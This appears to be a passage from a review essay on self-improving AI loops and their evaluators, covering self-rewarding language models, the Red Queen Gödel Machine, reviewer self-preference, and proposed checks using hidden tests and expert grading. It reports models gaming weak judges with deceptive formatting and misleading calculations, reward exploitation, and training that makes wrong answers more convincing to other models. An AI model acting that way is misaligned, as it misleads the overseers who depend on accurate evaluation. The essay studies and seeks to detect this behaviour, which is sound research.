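For two rounds, the internal and leaderboard scores rose together. In the third, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's main weakness. The model's internal score on these puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, and some candidates reached 0.93 to 0.94 overall, but their leaderboard scores stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

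The agents then did the opposite and gave equation puzzles less weight in training. The internal score on those puzzles fell, but the leaderboard score did not. Together, the two experiments suggested that equation puzzles were not holding the model back. The planning agent stopped asking for higher internal scores and looked for changes that might lower them while raising the leaderboard score. The final model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000.

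Shi and colleagues call this a discovery by the loop, which is partly true because the agents changed what they counted as evidence. But people had supplied the decisive evidence, and the planning agent's fixed instructions said that the leaderboard was authoritative and that a gap between the two scores was a warning. With only the internal score, the loop would have counted its third round as a major success. The campaign also ran only once, and because the agents used the leaderboard to guide their search, some of the last 0.01 may be luck.

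### Models trained on their own verdicts

An agent that trains on its own verdicts has no outside score to check them against. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, hoped that such a model could become a better judge as it got better at answering, so that human raters' ability would not limit it. They had Llama 2 70B answer requests, score its own answers and learn to prefer the ones it had scored highly. After three rounds, it was better at both answering and scoring. It also beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard where another model compares answers.

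Later work found several reasons why the gains stop. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the early methods did poorly in mathematics, so it has the model judge each step of a solution separately. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) traces the stall to the model's preferred and rejected answers becoming more alike, which leaves little to learn from comparing them. It therefore takes the rejected answers from the original, weaker model.

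Training with a weak judge may also teach the model to cheat. In *RLSR* (2025), models in training soon learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, but GPT-4o resisted these tricks. This suggests that models may not learn to fool stronger judges during training, at least in formal reasoning.

Some methods use no written verdict and instead reward a model for being confident or for giving the same answer repeatedly. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that these methods usually succeed early and then collapse. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the model's reward keeps rising while its accuracy falls, and in extreme cases it gives the same answer to every problem. More training data can make this worse. One study cited in that paper found that training was stable on up to 128 problems, but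 that models consistently exploited the reward with 512 or more.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) is more favourable to rewarding agreement. In its experiments, rewarding agreement worked as well as rewarding correct answers, although the trained model did no better than a vote among the untrained model's answers. Training on a judge's verdicts had a different fault. It turned the judge's tendencies into rules for the model. If several judges were all somewhat doubtful about a kind of answer, the trained model would not give it, and a panel of judges did not prevent this.

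### More convincing wrong answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. The model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on its verdicts for two rounds. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

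When Zhou rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and approval did not inflate. The inflation therefore came from the judge's reward, not the training method.

The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges that had taken no part in the training. In one run, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% before training to 57% after it with a Llama judge, and from 76% to 92% with a Gemma judge. A panel that approved an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all did so accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and an average of 65% after it, over three runs. Because training makes wrong answers look right to models in general, a reviewer that is a different model is a weaker safeguard against a trained author than against an untrained one.

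The difference between the approval rate and the true accuracy is

(1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected.

The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, because a model that is nearly always right gives few wrong answers for the judge to accept. When Zhou let the models reason, their starting accuracy was 76–88% and the gap was only 9–13 points. An agent is therefore fairly safe when it works on tasks it can already do. The risk is greatest on tasks it often fails, where it also most needs to improve.

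The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers at first, but only about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. When this method supplied the training reward, the rate stayed at zero. It worked partly because the judge could solve most of the problems when allowed to reason, while the author had to answer without reasoning. The method also needs a task with one short answer, so that the judge can compare its answer with the candidate's. Two good rewrites of an agent's memory code may have little in common, so a judge can't reject one just because it would have written the other.

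### The Red Queen Gödel Machine, step by step

If a fixed judge gets exploited and a self-trained judge drifts, the judge has to improve while something outside the loop keeps it accurate. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, summer 2026, revised October 2026) describes a system based on this idea. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.

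Each version in the system's archive is a whole workspace, which contains an agent that does the task, an evaluator and a part that edits the code of both. For writing papers, the search proceeds as follows:

1. The system freezes one reviewer. Until the next checkpoint, this reviewer scores every writer, so all the scores mean the same thing.
2. The system picks a promising workspace and edits a copy. As in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, how promising a workspace is depends on the results of its descendants too.
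3. Some edits produce new reviewers. The system tests them on papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
4. At the checkpoint, it compares the frozen reviewer with these challengers on the trusted papers. In a tie, the old reviewer stays.
5. If a challenger wins, it becomes the new frozen reviewer, and the system erases every score that depended on the old one. The writers and their papers remain, and get new scores when the search returns to them.
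6. The next checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last. This keeps the total work of rescoring to about twice the number of evaluations.

Step 4 compares reviewers using a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + right verdicts, 1 + wrong verdicts) distribution. A reviewer's true accuracy is probably higher than this. A challenger with 18 right verdicts out of 20 gets about 0.73, and one with 85 out of 100 gets about 0.78. The second wins despite its lower raw accuracy because its estimate is based on more verdicts.

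Erasing the scores matters because a writer's high rank may come from a reviewer that the system later found too lenient. In a control run that kept the old scores, a new reviewer barely changed the ranking. In a separate run that never replaced the reviewer, the best writer ended with all 75 of its papers accepted, so the reviewer could no longer tell good edits from bad ones.

### Results in proof grading and paper reviewing

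For mathematical proofs, the trusted examples are human-graded solutions to Olympiad problems. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a July news item from the University of Cambridge, reported that the system's graders were 9% more accurate than earlier ones and described the work as preliminary. In the October version, the system found a better grader than a search with a fixed evaluator did, at a third of the cost.

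A comparison with another model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, makes the benefit of replacing the evaluator less certain. On 548 graded proofs, the full system's grader matched the human grade 67.3% of the time. The grader from a search that also improved its graders, but never let them replace the evaluator, matched it 65.7% of the time. Both figures are uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

The proof writers also did better, though by little. Each wrote proofs for 20 problems, and three AI graders gave marks out of 7:

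| Proof writer | Average mark | Average without the system's own grader | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| Search with a fixed evaluator | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

The standard error of each average in the first column is about 0.4, so none of these differences is well established. Finding the Red Queen writer also took four times as much searching as finding the writer from the fixed-evaluator search.

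The results for paper writers look stronger. Each writer produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers decided which to accept:

| Reviewer | Writer from fixed-evaluator search | Red Queen writer, similar cost | Best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's prompt | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Reviewer from *Hyperagents* | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Reviewer from fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Red Queen's strict reviewer | 10% | 29% | 31% |
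| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The system's own reviewer does not explain the gain, since the average of the other three also rises, from 26% to 42% at similar cost.

### A reviewer that is harder on machine-written papers

The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search agreed with 88% of the human decisions on 100 held-out papers, more than any other reviewer in the study. But it accepted 64–86% of the machine-written papers and only 45% of the human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues treat this gap as self-preference.

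Their remedy makes use of the replaced reviewer's verdicts. The system collects the machine-written papers that this reviewer accepted, and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score is then

½ × share of good trusted papers accepted + ¼ × share of bad trusted papers rejected + ¼ × share of the collected papers rejected.

The first term stops a reviewer from winning by rejecting everything. The search settled on a reviewer that accepted 32% of the human-written papers and 29–31% of those by the Red Queen writers. It agreed with 80% of the human decisions.

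The method made the reviewer stricter with machine-written papers, but we can't tell from the study whether the reviewer is now too strict, too lenient or about right, because nobody measured those papers' merit. The reviewer could still be biased despite the similar acceptance rates, since a fair reviewer would accept far fewer machine-written papers if they were much worse than the human ones. The score also treats every collected paper as bad, although some may have deserved acceptance.

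### What the trusted examples leave open

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues concede in their plain account of the work that the trusted examples keep the evaluator from drifting but also limit it to what those examples can measure. The examples can fail in at least three ways.

The human decisions may be wrong. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, as Arbuzov recounts. A reviewer that learns to predict such decisions also learns some of their arbitrariness.

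The examples may be too few, especially if the system uses them to choose among many challenger evaluators. The winner's score is then partly luck, as with the best of ten prompts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with people on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune its prompt, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

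The agent's work may also grow less like the examples. People wrote the trusted papers, but during the search the reviewer judges papers by machines that have adapted to get its approval. The Red Queen system's coding experiment gives the best evidence, because tests showed which patches worked. The first three replacements of the reviewer raised its score on the trusted examples from 0.03 to 0.22. Yet every reviewer in the results table except the last accepted 82–100% of the failing patches. The last, which scored 0.48, accepted only 21% of them, but also only 35% of the patches that worked.

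The best coding agent appeared before that last reviewer took over. It solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), while the agent from the fixed-evaluator search solved 21 (75.0%). The reviewers up to then had approved nearly everything, so their verdicts probably contributed little. The improvement more likely came from the tests, which also guided the search, or from edits that improved code shared by the coder and the reviewer.

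The paper writers had no such tests. GPT-5.5 wrote the papers and also served as all four reviewers, with different instructions and code for each, so four approvals are much weaker evidence than four independent ones. Zhou's results are another reason for doubt, because a judge's approval also rose there across several models, without any gain in accuracy. The table above would look the same whether the papers became better or only more persuasive. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that no human experts graded the papers or the proofs.

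### How to tell whether such a loop stays accurate

The easiest experiment to run would use programming tasks whose tests are hidden from the loop. Only the evaluator's verdicts would guide the search, and the trusted examples would be the only source of correct answers. After the loop finished, researchers would run the hidden tests on a random sample of programs from each phase.

Researchers would need to record the share of failing programs that the evaluator accepted and the share of working ones that it rejected. The overall acceptance rate can hide these errors because they can cancel out. If 50 of 100 programs work, an evaluator that accepts 30 of these and 20 of the others accepts the right number but misjudges 40 programs. The loop stays accurate if neither error rate grows from phase to phase while the share of working programs rises. A final test with a longer time limit would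 show whether the agent had given up slow, correct solutions for fast ones.

Two other loops with the same budget would serve as controls. One would keep its first evaluator throughout, and the other would replace its evaluators without using trusted examples. Each design would need several complete runs, because one lucky edit early in a run can affect everything after it.

For papers, experts would have to replace the tests. At each checkpoint, they would grade a random sample of new machine-written papers, mixed with human-written ones and with authors' names removed. They would need to grade about 290 machine-written papers per checkpoint to have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 70% between two checkpoints. The system could later add these papers to its trusted examples to keep them closer to the agent's current work. The next check would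 then need a new sample, because a reviewer chosen for its verdicts on the old papers would score higher on them than on others.
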